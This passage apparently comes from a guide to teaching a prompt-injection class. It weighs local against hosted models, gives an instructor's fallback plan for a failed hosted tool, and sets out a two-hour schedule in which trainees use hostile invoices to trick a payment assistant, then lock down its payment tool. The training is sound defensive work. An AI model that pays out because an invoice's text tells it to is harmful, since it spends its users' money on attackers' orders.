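Local tools last longer, but they become outdated. A trainee who beats a small model from several years ago may learn tricks that no longer work on the assistants she will have to defend. The software around the model also ages, and Rueda Borrego warns that frozen images quickly collect unpatched vulnerabilities. This is a serious objection to using fixed versions in a real product, but it matters less for an exercise that is deliberately vulnerable, runs on a closed network and is deleted after class. The laptop running the exercise still needs updates, and an instructor who puts the application on the open internet for convenience exposes the host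 machine to attack by strangers.

Most programmes would probably do best to teach attacks on a hosted tool with a current model and keep one local exercise for teaching repairs. An old model does little harm in the local exercise, because the repair is in ordinary software and an easily fooled assistant gives it plenty to block.

### When the hosted tool fails that morning

Suppose the wholesaler class starts at 10:00 and lasts two hours. At 8:00 the instructor sends the hosted assistant one reference attack and one legitimate invoice, and both return an authentication error. She gives herself 15 minutes to check the provider's status page and try a spare key.

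At 8:15 she switches the settings to the second provider and runs 20 reference attempts and ten honest invoices. She can teach the class as planned if the results are close to the usual ones, but the provider's filter rejects most of the hostile invoices. At 8:45 she gives up on hosted models and starts the local one, which she tested the week before. She confirms that the machine can't reach the internet and makes no changes after 9:15.

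| Minutes into the class | What the trainees do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | Learn what the assistant does and which payments it must refuse | Slides |
| 15–40 | Read 20 unmarked logs, find the runs that lost money, and mark the step where software could have stopped each one | Recordings |
| 40–70 | Attack the assistant in groups of three | Local model |
| 70–105 | Restrict the payment tool, then test it with the recorded calls and the honest invoices | Application code and recordings |
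| 105–120 | Swap tools with another group and look for a bad payment that still gets through | Application code |

Working in groups of three limits the trainees to ten simultaneous conversations, and she has checked that the machine can handle that many. All the files are already on the trainees' laptops or on a USB stick, so nobody has to download anything.

If the local model also fails, the groups start on the payment tool half an hour early and write hostile calls to it by hand. The instructor postpones the graded attack test until she has a model with known reference results, because a score from an untested target would be unfair to whoever took the test that day.
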